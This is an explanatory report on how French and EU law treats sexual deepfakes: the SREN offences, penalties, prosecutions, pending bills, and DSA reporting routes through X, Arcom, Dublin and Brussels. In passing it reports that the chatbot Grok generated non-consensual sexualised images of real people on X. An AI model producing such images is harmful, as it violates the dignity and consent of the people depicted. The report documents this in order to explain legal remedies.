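# Sexual deepfakes in French law: the SREN offences, Arcom and the Grok case

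## Sexual deepfakes and the French and European authorities that deal with them

A deepfake (in French, *hypertrucage*) is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with software so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. A sexual deepfake shows the person naked or in a sexual scene. In May 2024, a statute on digital regulation known as the SREN law made it a specific crime in France to publish a sexual deepfake without the person's consent. It also put Arcom, the country's broadcasting regulator, in charge of coordinating how France supervises online platforms. Police, prosecutors, the European Commission and a regulator in Dublin have roles too. Some of them pursue the person who posted a deepfake, while others examine how the platform handles sexual deepfakes in general.

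According to Centre Hubertine Auclert's *Deepfakes à caractère sexuel*, a guide for professionals who support victims, the word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user with the pseudonym "deepfakes" posted faked pornographic videos of celebrities. It combines "deep learning", the branch of AI behind the videos, with "fake". The Ministère de la Justice's *Présentation des dispositions de droit pénal issues de la loi n° 2024-449* (2024), a circular to courts and prosecutors, broadly defines a deepfake (*hypertrucage*) as an AI technique that can merge or superimpose existing images and recordings, or create new ones.

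### From an ordinary photo to a sexual image

Nudification means using AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into one that shows them naked or nearly so. It is newer than face swapping, the technique used in the 2017 videos. Face swapping took skill and time, because someone had to collect many pictures of the victim, train a neural network on them, and paste the result frame by frame onto a pornographic performer's body.

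Most current tools use diffusion models instead. Developers train these models by adding random noise to millions of captioned pictures and teaching the network to predict that noise so it can remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and, over a few dozen steps, produce a new picture that fits a written description. A nudification app marks out the clothing in a photo, replaces those pixels with noise, and has the model fill the gap with bare skin. The model matches the new skin to the rest of the photo in tone, posture and lighting. The face stays the same, so people recognise the victim. The model makes up the body from patterns in its training pictures, because the photo holds no information about what was under the clothes. Chatbots that edit images produce a similar result by redrawing a photo the user uploads to fit a typed request, while keeping the person's likeness.

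Whether a tool will produce sexual deepfakes depends largely on the filters around the model. A company can screen the request, the uploaded photo and the finished image. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the filters off.

One or a few public photos are often enough to make a sexual deepfake, as the Centre Hubertine Auclert notes, and a profile picture or a professional portrait will do. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a post for the European Digital Media Observatory, Shultz describes apps that return a fake within seconds. Many do not work on pictures of men, which Shultz attributes to the data behind the tools.

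### How common they are, and whom they show

Nobody has a reliable count of sexual deepfakes in France. The most quoted figures come from Security Hero, a company that estimated in 2023 that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99% of the people they targeted were women. These percentages don't measure how many people have been targeted, and the 98% is probably out of date because ordinary AI video has spread so much since 2023.

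The best French source is a survey by Féministes contre le cyberharcèlement, Point de Contact and #StopFisha, three associations that work with victims. *Grande enquête sur les cyberviolences sexistes et sexuelles* (Adouki, Albrengues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,136 online questionnaires from the summer of 2025, of which 1,209 came from victims of sexist or sexual abuse involving digital tools. More than a quarter of these victims had had intimate content of themselves shared without consent, and 87% of that group were women. Deepfakes accounted for 7% of the shared content, and secret or forced recordings for 17%.

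Respondents volunteered after seeing the link on the associations' social media accounts, and Adouki and colleagues warn against reading the results as a national rate. The 7% also represents only around twenty people, from a group of about 300 that made up a quarter of the 1,209 respondents. The questionnaire closed in August 2025, some months before Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, made nudification available to a mass audience.

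In the survey, two-thirds of victims of non-consensual sharing also reported knowing the perpetrator in person, and most of those had been in a relationship with them. Private messaging was the most common channel, used in 66% of cases, against 30% for social networks (a case could involve several channels). Much of this abuse therefore happens where a regulator of public platforms can see little of it. But these figures cover intimate content of every kind, and deepfakes may spread differently.

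Politicians are the only group for whom something close to a census exists. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a policy brief for the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation with the same title as the earlier post, covered 5,872 sitting members of the 27 national parliaments in the EU. In July 2026 Shultz searched for each name on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or covert photos of women in public life. The search linked 138 women and nine men to such material. These were 7.3% of the women and 0.2% of the men, as Saliou (2026) reported in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques* for the French news site Next. After adjustment for age, seniority, political leaning and other factors, a woman's odds of being linked to such material were 33 times a man's. Women in cabinet or party leadership were more likely to be affected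 than their junior colleagues. As a check, Shultz also searched for 100 invented names. Only seven produced hits, and those matched the names of real adult performers.

Shultz's wording is that these members were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, and the second half of that phrase carries a lot of weight. A follow-up makes this visible. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 sites in late September and found 50 of them, 46 women and four men. That is about one in six of the women. The team then sorted the hits, and a member could fall into several groups:

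| What the search found | Members |
| --- | --- |
| A manipulated sexual image, live on a site | 8 |
| A "gateway" page that sets the politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification app | 22 |
| An active page, raw material or a forum request under the member's name | 11 |
| A search result whose content has gone, or perhaps never existed | 37 |
| A search result from a site that the authorities have taken down | 26 |

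All eight members with a live image were women, roughly 3% of the women in the Parliament. "One in six" is a fair measure of how many have names that appear in this trade, not of how many have a fake nude online. Even the 3% probably underestimates how many have had an image made of them, because a Google search does not cover private chats.

The available figures for children are counts of files rather than victims. Jonniaux (2026), in *Les deepfakes pédopornographiques ont explosé ces derniers mois*, reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child abuse material and has it removed, identified 3,440 photorealistic AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. More intensive searching by analysts may explain some of this increase, but it is unlikely to account for a 260-fold rise.

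Shultz's two texts report different findings on whether laws against sexual deepfakes reduce how often legislators appear on these sites. In the post's preliminary results, which covered about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies, those in countries with a specific law appeared less often. The larger audit, which included France and other countries, found no such difference, even though France has a law. Shultz takes this as a sign of weak enforcement, but the test may also be unable to detect much either way. The sites are often outside the EU and anyone in the world can use them, so a French law could deter people in France without changing how often French deputies appear there.

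### Punishing a person and supervising a platform

If a man runs a colleague's profile photo through a nudification app and posts the result on X, two bodies of law apply, and each covers a different issue.

A criminal case determines who is guilty of publishing a particular sexual deepfake. Police identify a suspect, a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges, and a court may impose a prison sentence or a fine if it convicts. A company can also be prosecuted if it committed or assisted an offence. The outcome depends on the facts of the case and whether they can be proved.

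Under platform regulation, authorities examine whether X handles such images properly in general, including whether users can report them easily, whether the company acts on reports, and whether it has examined the risks its own features create. The main text is the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation that sets online platforms' duties regarding illegal content. A regulator that finds a failure can order changes or fine the company, sometimes heavily, but its decision does not determine whether the man who posted the picture committed a crime.

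A host, meaning a service that stores users' content, is liable for that content only if it knows the content is illegal and fails to act. A victim's report may give the platform that knowledge, and so make it liable if it does not act.

Each approach has a gap. A prosecution needs a suspect, and the people who post these images are often hard to identify. The DSA's strictest duties, including the duty to assess risks such as gender-based violence, apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Shultz and colleagues point out that the 200 sites in their audit are small and often outside the EU. Such sites only have to respond to reports, and the DSA sets no fixed deadline for removal. The EU has since added a third approach, which targets the tools used to make the images. In December 2026, the Commission announced that a ban on nudification apps had begun to apply under the AI Act,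 the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

### Who does what

On the criminal side, most people's first contact is Pharos, the online platform where anyone can report illegal internet content to the French state. The police officers and gendarmes who run it assess reports and pass those worth pursuing to investigators. A report to Pharos is not a criminal complaint, which a victim files separately with the police or a prosecutor.

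Large cases against online services tend to go to the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, known to lawyers as J3. Its prosecutors have nationwide jurisdiction over attacks on computer systems and experience with platforms as suspects. One of their inquiries led to the August 2024 arrest of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram. Prosecutors direct the police at the start of a case, but if it is serious or complex they can ask for a judicial investigation, which independent investigating judges lead.

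On the regulatory side, Arcom was created on 1 January 2022, when France merged its broadcasting regulator, the CSA, with Hadopi, the agency that fought online piracy. It is an independent public authority with a board of nine, and ministers cannot give it instructions. Its older work is licensing and supervising television and radio. The SREN law made it France's Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that each member state must name to supervise the DSA and receive users' complaints. It shares the supervision with the data protection authority, the CNIL, and the consumer protection directorate, the DGCCRF. Arcom also certifies trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports platforms must treat with priority. These include Point de Contact and e-Enfance, a child protection association that runs the 3018 helpline.

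For X, though, the lead regulator is the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, rather than Arcom. The DSA gives that role to the country where a company has its main EU establishment, and X's is in Dublin. Coimisiún na Meán is a media commission that Ireland set up in 2023. When a user in France complains to Arcom about X, Arcom can forward the complaint to the Irish commission.

The European Commission ranks above both in supervising the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. X has been on its list since April 2023. Only the Commission can enforce the extra duties that apply to platforms of that size, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A French deputy who thinks that an image tool on X breaks the law can therefore turn to several authorities. Prosecutors in Paris can bring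 a criminal case, but the power to make X change its systems under the DSA lies mainly with the Commission and the Irish regulator.

### The SREN law

The statute's full name is law no. 2024-449 of 21 May 2024 to secure and regulate the digital space, and very little of it concerns sexual deepfakes. The government introduced the bill in the Senate in May 2023, largely to adapt French law to new EU regulations, including the DSA, and added measures of its own. The National Assembly committee's report, *Projet de loi visant à sécuriser et réguler l'espace numérique* (Midy, Clapot and colleagues, 2023), covers age checks on pornographic sites, a filter against online scams, fees for moving data between cloud providers, games with tradable digital objects, and data on holiday lets. Article 25 of the bill designated Arcom as coordinator.

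The Senate added the deepfake offences to the government's bill as articles 4 bis and 5 ter, and both stayed in the bill. Parliament passed it in April 2024. On 17 May the Constitutional Council struck out another addition, a general offence of online insult, and the President signed the rest on 21 May. The criminal provisions took effect on 23 May, three months after the DSA began to apply in full.

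In the SREN law's final numbering, two articles deal directly with deepfakes. Article 15 extends an existing offence, Article 226-8 of the Criminal Code, to cover AI-generated content as well as montages. Article 21 creates an offence, Article 226-8-1, for sexual material.

Several related provisions can apply to the same cases. Under article 16, a court can suspend the social media accounts an offender used for up to six months, or up to a year for a repeat offender. The Ministère de la Justice lists both deepfake offences among those that qualify. A platform that fails to block a suspended account risks a fine of €75,000. Article 17 raises the penalty for online blackmail with sexual images, and the ministry's summary does not limit this to genuine images. Hosts that ignore an official demand to remove child abuse material within 24 hours already faced criminal penalties, and under article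 4 the fine for habitual offenders can now reach 4% of worldwide turnover. The ministry's circular describes no equivalent 24-hour rule for sexual deepfakes of adults.

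## What the SREN law makes a crime

Before 2024, Article 226-8 of the Criminal Code already made it an offence to publish a *montage* of someone's words or image without their consent. A montage combines existing material, such as one woman's face and another's body. In a January 2024 reply to *Encadrement de l'utilisation des « deepfakes »*, a written question from the deputy Naegelen, the government explained why it wanted to change the article. It said that deepfakes generated by AI without a prior recording fell outside the Code's notion of a montage and made up a growing share of all deepfakes.

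Warsmann raised this worry before generative AI, in *atteintes à la représentation de la personne*, a written question from the 1997 to 2002 parliament. He argued that the article didn't suit digital pictures, because software processes an image instead of assembling it from parts.

The size of the gap in practice is less clear. The Ministère de la Justice told courts in its circular that they could already punish sexual deepfakes under the old Article 226-8. This is consistent with the government's answer if the circular refers to altered photos and the answer refers to pictures made from nothing. French courts must read criminal statutes strictly, so a defendant whose picture came entirely from a model could have argued that the old article did not cover it. A nudified photo falls between the two, since the face and background are original and the model invents the body. The question still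 matters for acts before 23 May 2024, because Article 226-8-1, the new sexual offence, does not apply to them and prosecutors have to rely on Article 226-8 as it stood at the time.

### The elements of the two offences

Both articles now cover montages, as well as visual or sound content generated by "algorithmic processing" that shows a person's image or reproduces their words, including cloned voices. The person must be real, so neither article covers an invented figure who resembles nobody. For Article 226-8-1, the content must also be sexual in character.

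The criminal act is to bring this material to the attention of "the public or a third party", by any means. Parliament adopted this wording in 2024 to replace the narrower verb "publish" in Article 226-8. One recipient is enough, so the offence covers private messages, the most common channel for non-consensual sharing in the 2025 survey of victims. People other than the maker can also commit the offence, such as a friend who knowingly forwards the picture.

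A man who sends the picture only to the woman it shows has probably not shown it to a third party. If he uses it to threaten her, he commits blackmail instead. A victims' guide from the Paris university Panthéon-Sorbonne (2024) gives the maximum penalty for blackmail as five years in prison and a €75,000 fine, or seven years and €100,000 if he does it online with sexual images.

The words "without their consent" come at the end of a long clause in Article 226-8-1 and may refer to either making the image or showing it. The Ministère de la Justice applies them to showing it in its paraphrase. On that reading, a woman who lets her partner make a fake nude of her for the two of them has not agreed to let his friends see it.

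Under the SREN law, victims don't have to prove that the picture harmed them. The Centre Hubertine Auclert notes that before 2024, victims who relied on the laws on privacy, identity theft or harassment had to show concrete damage, such as a serious or repeated effect on their lives.

The two articles differ most in how they treat labels. Article 226-8 applies if the content is not obviously fake or if nobody has expressly said that it is fake. Read literally, this would cover an obvious but unlabelled parody. The ministry's circular implies a narrower reading, under which a fake is lawful if it is either obvious or labelled. Article 226-8-1 has no such condition. In its reply to Naegelen, the government confirmed that sharing a sexual deepfake remains an offence even when the person sharing it says that it is a deepfake.

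Labelling a deepfake as AI-generated can avoid liability under Article 226-8 but not under Article 226-8-1. This makes sense if the two articles address different harms. Article 226-8 addresses deception, since viewers may believe that the person really said or did the thing, and a clear label prevents that. A label on a fake nude prevents much less, because the woman's colleagues still see her face on a naked body, and she never agreed to that. If a label were a defence, anyone could escape liability by typing "AI" under the picture. Article 226-8-1 has no exception for satire either, so a crude sexual montage of a minister falls within its wording, and the defence would have to rest on freedom of expression.

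### Penalties

| Offence | Basic maximum | Maximum when online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfake whose falsity is neither obvious nor stated (Article 226-8) | 1 year, €15,000 | 2 years, €45,000 |
| Sexual deepfake, labelled or not (Article 226-8-1) | 2 years, €60,000 | 3 years, €75,000 |
| Pornographic image of a minor (Article 227-23) | 5 years, €75,000 | 7 years, €100,000, if sent to an unspecified public |

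The one-year basic penalty for ordinary deepfakes predates the 2024 SREN law, which did not change it. It appears in Centre Hubertine Auclert's *Que dit la loi face au cybersexisme* (2022). The other figures for Articles 226-8 and 226-8-1 come from *Impact des « deepfakes » sur la cybersécurité*, the government's June 2025 answer to the deputy Duby-Muller. The Paris prosecutor's office gave the same maximums for sexual deepfakes in a press release of 12 June 2026 (Parquet de Paris, 2026). The maximum prison term does not rise with the number of victims, because a French court that tries several offences together can impose only one prison term, up to the highest maximum among them.

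For either offence, a court can also suspend the accounts used for the crime, and the offender may not open new ones on the same services during the suspension. This is not a general ban on using social networks, although the government's answer to Duby-Muller makes it sound like one. Violating the suspension carries up to two years in prison and a €30,000 fine. After three months, the offender can ask the court to lift it. A judge can also forbid a suspect to use the accounts before trial, and a court can order a course on respect for others online.

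The Ministère de la Justice's circular limits the measure to online platforms, meaning services that store users' content and distribute it to the public. An account used only for private messaging probably doesn't qualify.

### A colleague's photo, step by step

If a man uses an app to digitally undress a colleague in a portrait from the company website and keeps the result on his phone, he has not yet committed either deepfake offence, because nobody else has seen the image. Uploading the portrait to the app doesn't change this, because the picture he sends is unaltered.

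He commits a crime under Article 226-8-1 only when he then sends the fake to three friends in a private chat, because the picture is sexual, she has not consented, and the friends are third parties. The maximum penalty is probably the basic one of two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. The higher penalty requires the use of a service of "communication to the public online", and French law does not normally treat private correspondence as that. The Centre Hubertine Auclert gives public Instagram posts as its example of the more serious offence. A chat group with thousands of members would be harder to call private.

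A week later he posts the picture on X with the caption "AI". The maximum penalty rises to three years in prison and a €75,000 fine. The caption is no defence to this charge, though it would be to one under Article 226-8. If the fake had shown her asleep at her desk instead, the caption would probably have protected him from conviction under either article, but she could still sue him for using her image.

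### Bikinis, transparent clothes and minors

Article 226-8-1 does not require nudity. This matters because many image tools refuse to produce full nudity but will put a woman in a bikini or in wet or transparent clothes. The content must have a "sexual character", which the article does not define. The same expression appears in Article 226-2-1, a neighbouring offence on sharing genuine sexual recordings. The Constitutional Council upheld that offence in 2021 (Conseil constitutionnel, *Commentaire Décision n° 2021-933 QPC du 30 septembre 2021*, 2021), which suggests that the expression is precise enough for a criminal statute. But the decision does not settle whether an image of a woman in a bikini has a sexual character.

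Transparent clothing that shows the breasts or genitals seems fairly easy to classify as sexual, because the picture shows what a nude would. A bikini is harder, because millions of people post beach photos that nobody would call sexual. A court would presumably look at the pose, the framing and what the user asked for. A request to strip a woman in an office portrait down to a string bikini would suggest that the image is sexual. This is a prediction, and a defendant could reasonably contest it.

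If the court decided that the picture was not sexual, only Article 226-8 could apply, and it does not cover pictures that are obviously fake. When users publicly ask a chatbot for a picture on a social network, the request often appears directly above the result and makes it clear that the picture is fake. A humiliating bikini picture could then fall outside both offences.

Prosecutors have a much stronger text when the victim is a minor. Article 227-23 covers any pornographic "image or representation" of a minor, and "representation" is broad enough to include images not taken with a camera. The article also covers acts that come before sharing. Making such an image in order to distribute it is an offence, and if the child is under 15, making it is an offence whatever the purpose. Possessing it is an offence whatever the minor's age. If the man in the example had undressed a photo of a 14-year-old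 pupil, he would have committed a crime even before showing it to anyone.

This offence covers only "pornographic" images, a narrower category than "sexual" ones. A fake of a 16-year-old in underwear and a suggestive pose might not qualify. The case would then fall under Article 226-8-1, whose penalties are the same whether the victim is a child or an adult. A group of left-wing deputies tried to change that with *Amendement n° 604* (Chassaigne, Bourouaha and colleagues, 2023), which proposed five years in prison and a €75,000 fine for sexual deepfakes of minors and cited fake nudes of teenage girls. The Assembly rejected the amendment.

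### Prosecutions so far

Few cases have become public. In the clearest conviction, a court in Coutances, Normandy, sentenced a 20-year-old man on 14 May 2025, as Joan (2025) reported for the broadcaster France 3 in *Ce que l'on sait sur l'affaire des "deepfakes"*. The man had put the faces of 13 girls and young women, aged 12 to 20, onto naked bodies in photos and videos, which circulated in March 2025. Eleven were minors, and several went to the same private school. He told the court that he had wanted revenge on one of them for refusing to send him photos, and had added the others to cover his tracks. He usually used a VPN, but investigators traced him through a family member's account that he had used once.

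The court found him guilty on all counts and gave him a two-year suspended sentence with probation. It also ordered treatment and training, barred him from contacting the victims, banned him from working with minors for five years, and suspended the social media accounts he had used. He had to compensate the victims who joined the case, and his name was added to the national register of sexual and violent offenders.

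Joan does not give the articles of the Criminal Code that the court applied, so the case cannot reliably be cited as a conviction under Article 226-8-1. The facts fit that article, but police also found child abuse images on his phone, and the entry in the offenders' register suggests that crimes against minors weighed heavily in the result.

The second case definitely involves the new offence. On 12 June 2026 the Parquet de Paris announced charges against an IT specialist from Nice whom it suspects of running CFake, a website for sexual deepfakes. The US Justice Department had alerted Paris in May and handed over the site's server, which it had seized in the United States. According to the prosecutors, the site dated from 2007 and held more than 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people. It had 200,000 user accounts and nearly four million views a month. Gendarmes seized cryptocurrency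 worth €48,521, which prosecutors described as advertising income.

The charges are complicity in distributing sexual deepfakes and running an online platform that enables illegal transactions. The platform charge carries a much higher maximum penalty, seven years in prison and a €500,000 fine. The complicity charge shows how prosecutors can use Article 226-8-1 against someone who gives others the means to publish. Whether that could extend to X or its AI company is an issue in the Grok case. The trial was due on 7 July 2026. The OECD's *Administrator of Global Deepfake Porn Site Faces Trial in Paris* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, is dated the same day and gives no verdict.

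The OECD entry describes all 300,000 items as AI-generated. That can't be right, because the site opened ten years before the first deepfakes, and many of the older pictures must be hand-made montages. Article 226-8-1 covers both, so the distinction doesn't affect the charge. The upload dates matter more. At the 50 or so uploads a day that prosecutors report, the site would have added roughly 37,000 items, about an eighth of the total, between the law's entry into force and the arrest. For earlier uploads, prosecutors would need the old Article 226-8, under which the word "fake" in the site's name provides an obvious defence.

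### The bills to punish creation

In the worked example, the law did not cover the man's first step, and deputies have been trying to change this since they considered the SREN bill. *Amendement n° 862* (Balanant, 2023) proposed four years in prison and a €120,000 fine for producing a sexual deepfake in order to publish it, on the grounds that the person who makes the image deserves a heavier penalty than someone who only passes it on. The Assembly rejected this too.

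Two later bills, both led by the deputy Alexandra Martin, would drop the requirement of a plan to publish. Bill no. 1088, *Proposition de loi visant à renforcer la protection des mineurs en ligne* (Martin, Taite et al., 2025), would add creation and production to Article 226-8-1, but only for AI content. It would also amend Article 227-23 to set a penalty of seven years in prison and a €350,000 fine for making or sharing any sexual AI content that shows a minor. Because the amendment covers "sexual" rather than "pornographic" content, it would close the gap for suggestive pictures of teenagers. Anyone who misused personal data to build a model for such images would risk ten years in prison.

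Bill no. 2829, *Proposition de loi visant à lutter contre la pédocriminalité en ligne* (Martin, Corneloup and colleagues, 2026), followed on 26 May 2026. It would extend the ban on creation to hand-made montages. Creating sexual AI images of a minor would carry five years in prison and a €75,000 fine, a lower penalty than in the first bill. A new Article 226-8-2 would punish building or distributing AI models "manifestly designed" for non-consensual sexual content with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €300,000.

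Neither bill had changed the law by June 2026, when the Paris prosecutors still described the offence as distribution. The Assembly referred each bill to its law committee on registration, the last recorded step for either. The second bill repeats much of the first, which suggests that the first had stalled.

One argument for punishing the creation of sexual deepfakes is that a fake nude threatens the victim even before anyone shares it. A colleague who has one on his phone can send it anywhere in seconds, and no court can bring it back. A creation offence would let police act before that happens. It would also help when several people had the file and nobody can prove who sent it first. According to the Centre Hubertine Auclert, lawyers and victims' associations had pressed for an offence that covered both creation and distribution, but the SREN law covered only distribution. In the 2026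 bill, Martin and colleagues also argue from the scale of the problem, citing a 1,325% rise in reports of AI-generated child abuse material between 2023 and 2024. That figure supports the measures on minors better than the general ban, since Article 227-23 already treats children differently.

On the other side, the lawyer Rachel-Flore Pardo, whom the Centre Hubertine Auclert quotes, thinks French law is sufficient in theory and that the problem is how it is applied. The centre lists obstacles that support this view: anonymous offenders, police who lack training and sometimes turn complainants away, and investigations that produce no result. A new offence would fix none of these. It would also be hard to enforce, because police rarely learn of an image that nobody has shared unless they already have the suspect's phone for another reason. Some people will also object on principle to prosecuting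 a person, possibly a teenager, for a picture that no one else has seen.

The 2026 bill also has a drafting problem, because it would set two different maximum sentences for making a sexual deepfake with AI. Its second article would punish creation the same way as offline sharing, with up to two years in prison. But the proposed Article 226-8-2 would set a maximum of five years for anyone who uses an AI system to produce sexual content without the person's consent. The man with the app could therefore face five years for making the picture and three for posting it on X.

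## What Arcom can do to get an image removed

Arcom can check whether a platform handles reports properly, take complaints from people whose reports produced no result, and pass those complaints to the authority with power over the company. It cannot order X to take down a sexual deepfake. The platform decides first whether to remove a picture. If it refuses, a court can order removal, and the police can demand it when the picture shows a minor.

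Arcom set out its role on 15 January 2026, in a statement about Grok's images on X. According to *X warned by French media regulator on Grok’s sexualized images* (2026), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, Arcom warned that X is liable if it fails to act on reports of non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material generated by Grok. Users must be able to flag such content easily and have a human review any decision they contest. If X does not meet these obligations, people affected should complain to Arcom, which would gather evidence for enforcing the DSA and might refer the matter to French prosecutors or the Irish regulator. Such a complaint helps build a case about X's conduct, but may do little to get the image itself removed.

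### One victim's report, from X to Arcom

Suppose the woman in the earlier example finds the fake nude that her colleague posted on X. The DSA gives her several ways to act:

| Step | DSA article | Who decides | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report to the platform | 16 | X | No fixed limit |
| Internal appeal | 20 | X, with human review | Six months to appeal, no fixed limit for the answer |
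| Out-of-court dispute | 21 | A certified independent body, whose decision does not bind X | 90 days, or up to 180 in complex cases |
| Report through a trusted flagger | 22 | X, which must give it priority | No fixed limit |
| Complaint to the regulator | 53 | Arcom, then the authority responsible for X | No fixed limit |

Her report has to give the exact web address of the post, explain why it is illegal, and include her name, her email address and a statement that she is acting in good faith. Someone reporting child abuse material can leave out the name and email address. The explanation matters most, because a report exposes the platform to liability only if a careful reviewer could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A fake nude easily passes that test once the woman in it writes that it is fake and that she never agreed to its publication. A bikini picture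 may not, because a court could find that it has no "sexual character".

X must confirm that it has received the report and decide "without undue delay", which the DSA does not define in hours or days. If X removes the post, Article 17 entitles the man who posted it to a statement of reasons. If X leaves the post up, it must tell the victim its decision and how to contest it, but Article 17 does not entitle her to a statement of reasons, so she may get less explanation than he would have received for a removal.

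Removal also applies only to the post she reported, and copies may already be elsewhere. *Grok Unleashed*, a study by the European non-profit AI Forensics, lists a link to StopNCII.org among X's safeguards. StopNCII.org turns intimate images into digital fingerprints so that platforms can block known copies. This helps against reposting, but a new fake that a chatbot makes from the same portrait will have a different fingerprint.

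If X refuses, she can appeal free of charge. X must give reasons this time, and it cannot leave the decision entirely to software, because qualified staff must supervise it. This is the human review that Arcom mentioned in January. Small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, don't have to offer an appeal unless they run a very large platform. Many specialist deepfake sites are probably small enough to be exempt.

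She can also take the dispute, at little or no cost, to any body that a national regulator in the EU has certified for such cases. But the process can take three months, which is slow when a picture can spread in an afternoon, and X can ignore the outcome.

It is often better for a victim to start with a trusted flagger, such as Point de Contact or e-Enfance, and she doesn't have to wait for X to reject her own report first. The flagger can check the picture, set out the legal grounds and submit a report that X must handle before ordinary ones, though X still decides whether to remove the picture.

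Point de Contact's *Rapport de Transparence 2025* (2026) gives some idea of how well this works. If the figures follow the order of the legend, its chart of content reported to online services shows 27,491 items under child protection (about 93% of the total), 1,532 under sexual violence, 400 under attacks on dignity, 123 under attacks on identity and 94 under illegal speech. Sexual deepfakes of adults are presumably in the other 7%, but the chart doesn't count them separately.

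Point de Contact found that, excluding the French hosting company OVHcloud, only seven in ten reported items had become inaccessible. That is a poor result for an organisation whose reports are mostly about child abuse. But the figure doesn't measure X's performance, because it combines many services, some of which may not be online platforms with a duty to prioritise trusted flaggers' reports. Point de Contact wants that duty widened and proposes an EU fund for trusted flaggers, which could draw on DSA fines.

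The complaint to Arcom comes last in the table, but the DSA doesn't require her to complete the other steps first. Her complaint must be about something X did wrong as a platform, such as ignoring her report or hiding the reporting form. Copies of her report and X's reply are therefore more useful to Arcom than the picture alone. Arcom assesses the complaint and, where appropriate, forwards it to the regulator in the company's home country, and may add an opinion. She has a right to be heard and to be told how the complaint is progressing.

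A woman who complains to Arcom may have to wait for a response. In November, *L'Arcom engorgée par des saisines générées à la chaîne par l'IA* (Paquette, 2026), published by the news site L'Informé, reported that hundreds of mass-produced, AI-written complaints about posts and videos on services such as TikTok, Facebook and Instagram were clogging Arcom. Hundreds is not many for a national regulator, so if they are enough to cause a backlog, Arcom probably has few people reading complaints. The figure doesn't show how many genuine complaints concern sexual images.

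### Who can order removal

Article 9 of the DSA sets out what an official order to remove illegal content must contain and how the platform must respond. The power to issue one has to come from another law, and French law gives Arcom no such power over images that fall under Article 226-8-1. Under Article 51, Arcom can fine a platform established in France and order it to stop breaching the DSA. Such an order could require a working reporting system, but it would not be a ruling that a particular picture is illegal, and it could not be addressed to X, whose EU base is in Dublin.

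The police have a stronger power than Arcom, but only over certain kinds of content. Under article 6-1 of France's 2004 law on confidence in the digital economy, the unit behind Pharos can demand that a host remove child abuse material, terrorist content and a few other categories that Parliament has added. No judge has to approve the demand in advance. If the material is still up after 24 hours, the police can have internet providers block it. Arcom cannot make these demands itself, but it appoints an independent expert who checks them and can challenge them in the administrative courts.

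The 24-hour rule doesn't cover sexual deepfakes of adults, though Pharos can still alert a platform to one. The government divided the work similarly over Grok in January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced investigation into X over Grok-generated sexist and sexual content*, the government went to the public prosecutor and Pharos to seek immediate removal, and to Arcom about X's possible failure to meet its duties.

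An adult victim who wants a binding order has to go to a civil court. Article 6-3 of the 2004 law lets the president of the court use an accelerated procedure to order measures that prevent or stop harm caused by online content. The order can be made against anyone who can help, so she can bring the case against X without knowing who posted the picture. The judge doesn't have to find that anyone committed a crime, so she can also rely on her right to her own image to challenge a humiliating bikini picture that falls outside both deepfake offences. The drawbacks are the cost of a lawyer, the need to preserve evidence before the post disappears, and a wait of more than a few hours even under the accelerated procedure.

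Parliament gave Arcom direct powers over other sexual content. The final negotiated text of the SREN bill, which the Sénat published in March 2024, required Arcom to set a technical standard for age checks on pornographic sites within two months of the law's promulgation. Arcom can fine sites that don't comply and have internet providers block them. Arcom's *Protection of persons under 18 online* (2025) announced formal notices to five pornographic sites based in the EU, after warning letters that June. In principle, Arcom could use the same procedure against a deepfake site with no age check. Blocking would cut off French users' access to the whole site, but the images would stay on its server.

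Article 6 of the 2004 law lists offences that hosts must help to combat. In 2023, some deputies tabled amendments to the SREN bill that would have added Article 226-8-1 to the list, but the amendments lapsed without the Assembly voting on their merits. Parliament later rewrote the whole of Article 6 to fit the DSA, so the lapse alone doesn't show whether the offence is on the list today.

The list makes little difference to someone reporting a picture. Hosts must process reports of any kind of illegal content, including sexual deepfakes, and can be held liable if they knowingly leave it online. A place on the list would matter more for what hosts do without a victim's report, such as alerting the authorities. Article 18 of the DSA already requires them to tell the police when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This covers child abuse, but probably not most fake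 nudes of adults. Article 8 forbids member states from requiring hosts to monitor everything their users post.

### How a complaint about X reaches Dublin or Brussels

Arcom can forward the woman's complaint to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, and can also use Article 58 to formally ask it to investigate. The Irish regulator then has two months to reply with its assessment and any action it plans. If it doesn't reply, or Arcom disagrees with the reply, Arcom can refer the matter to the Commission. Arcom cannot use Article 58 once the Commission has begun investigating the same suspected breach.

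Which authority acts depends on what X did wrong. Ignoring a report or refusing a human review breaches duties that apply to platforms of many sizes. Either Ireland or the Commission can enforce those duties against X, but Ireland must leave the matter to the Commission if the Commission opens proceedings on the same point. Only the Commission enforces the extra duties of the largest platforms (Articles 33 to 43), including risk assessment (Article 34) and risk reduction (Article 35). Ireland may therefore handle a complaint that X failed to process one report. If the complaint is that X should never have launched an undressing tool without safeguards, it is a matter for the Commission, and Arcom can ask the Commission directly to look into it under Article 65.

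Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, made the same distinction in its statement on Grok. It said the Commission was responsible for very large platforms' risk duties, and advised anyone worried about a particular image to report it to the Irish police. It does use its own powers against X on other matters. On 8 September, *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026) announced the regulator's first formal investigation under that Irish code, into X's age checks.

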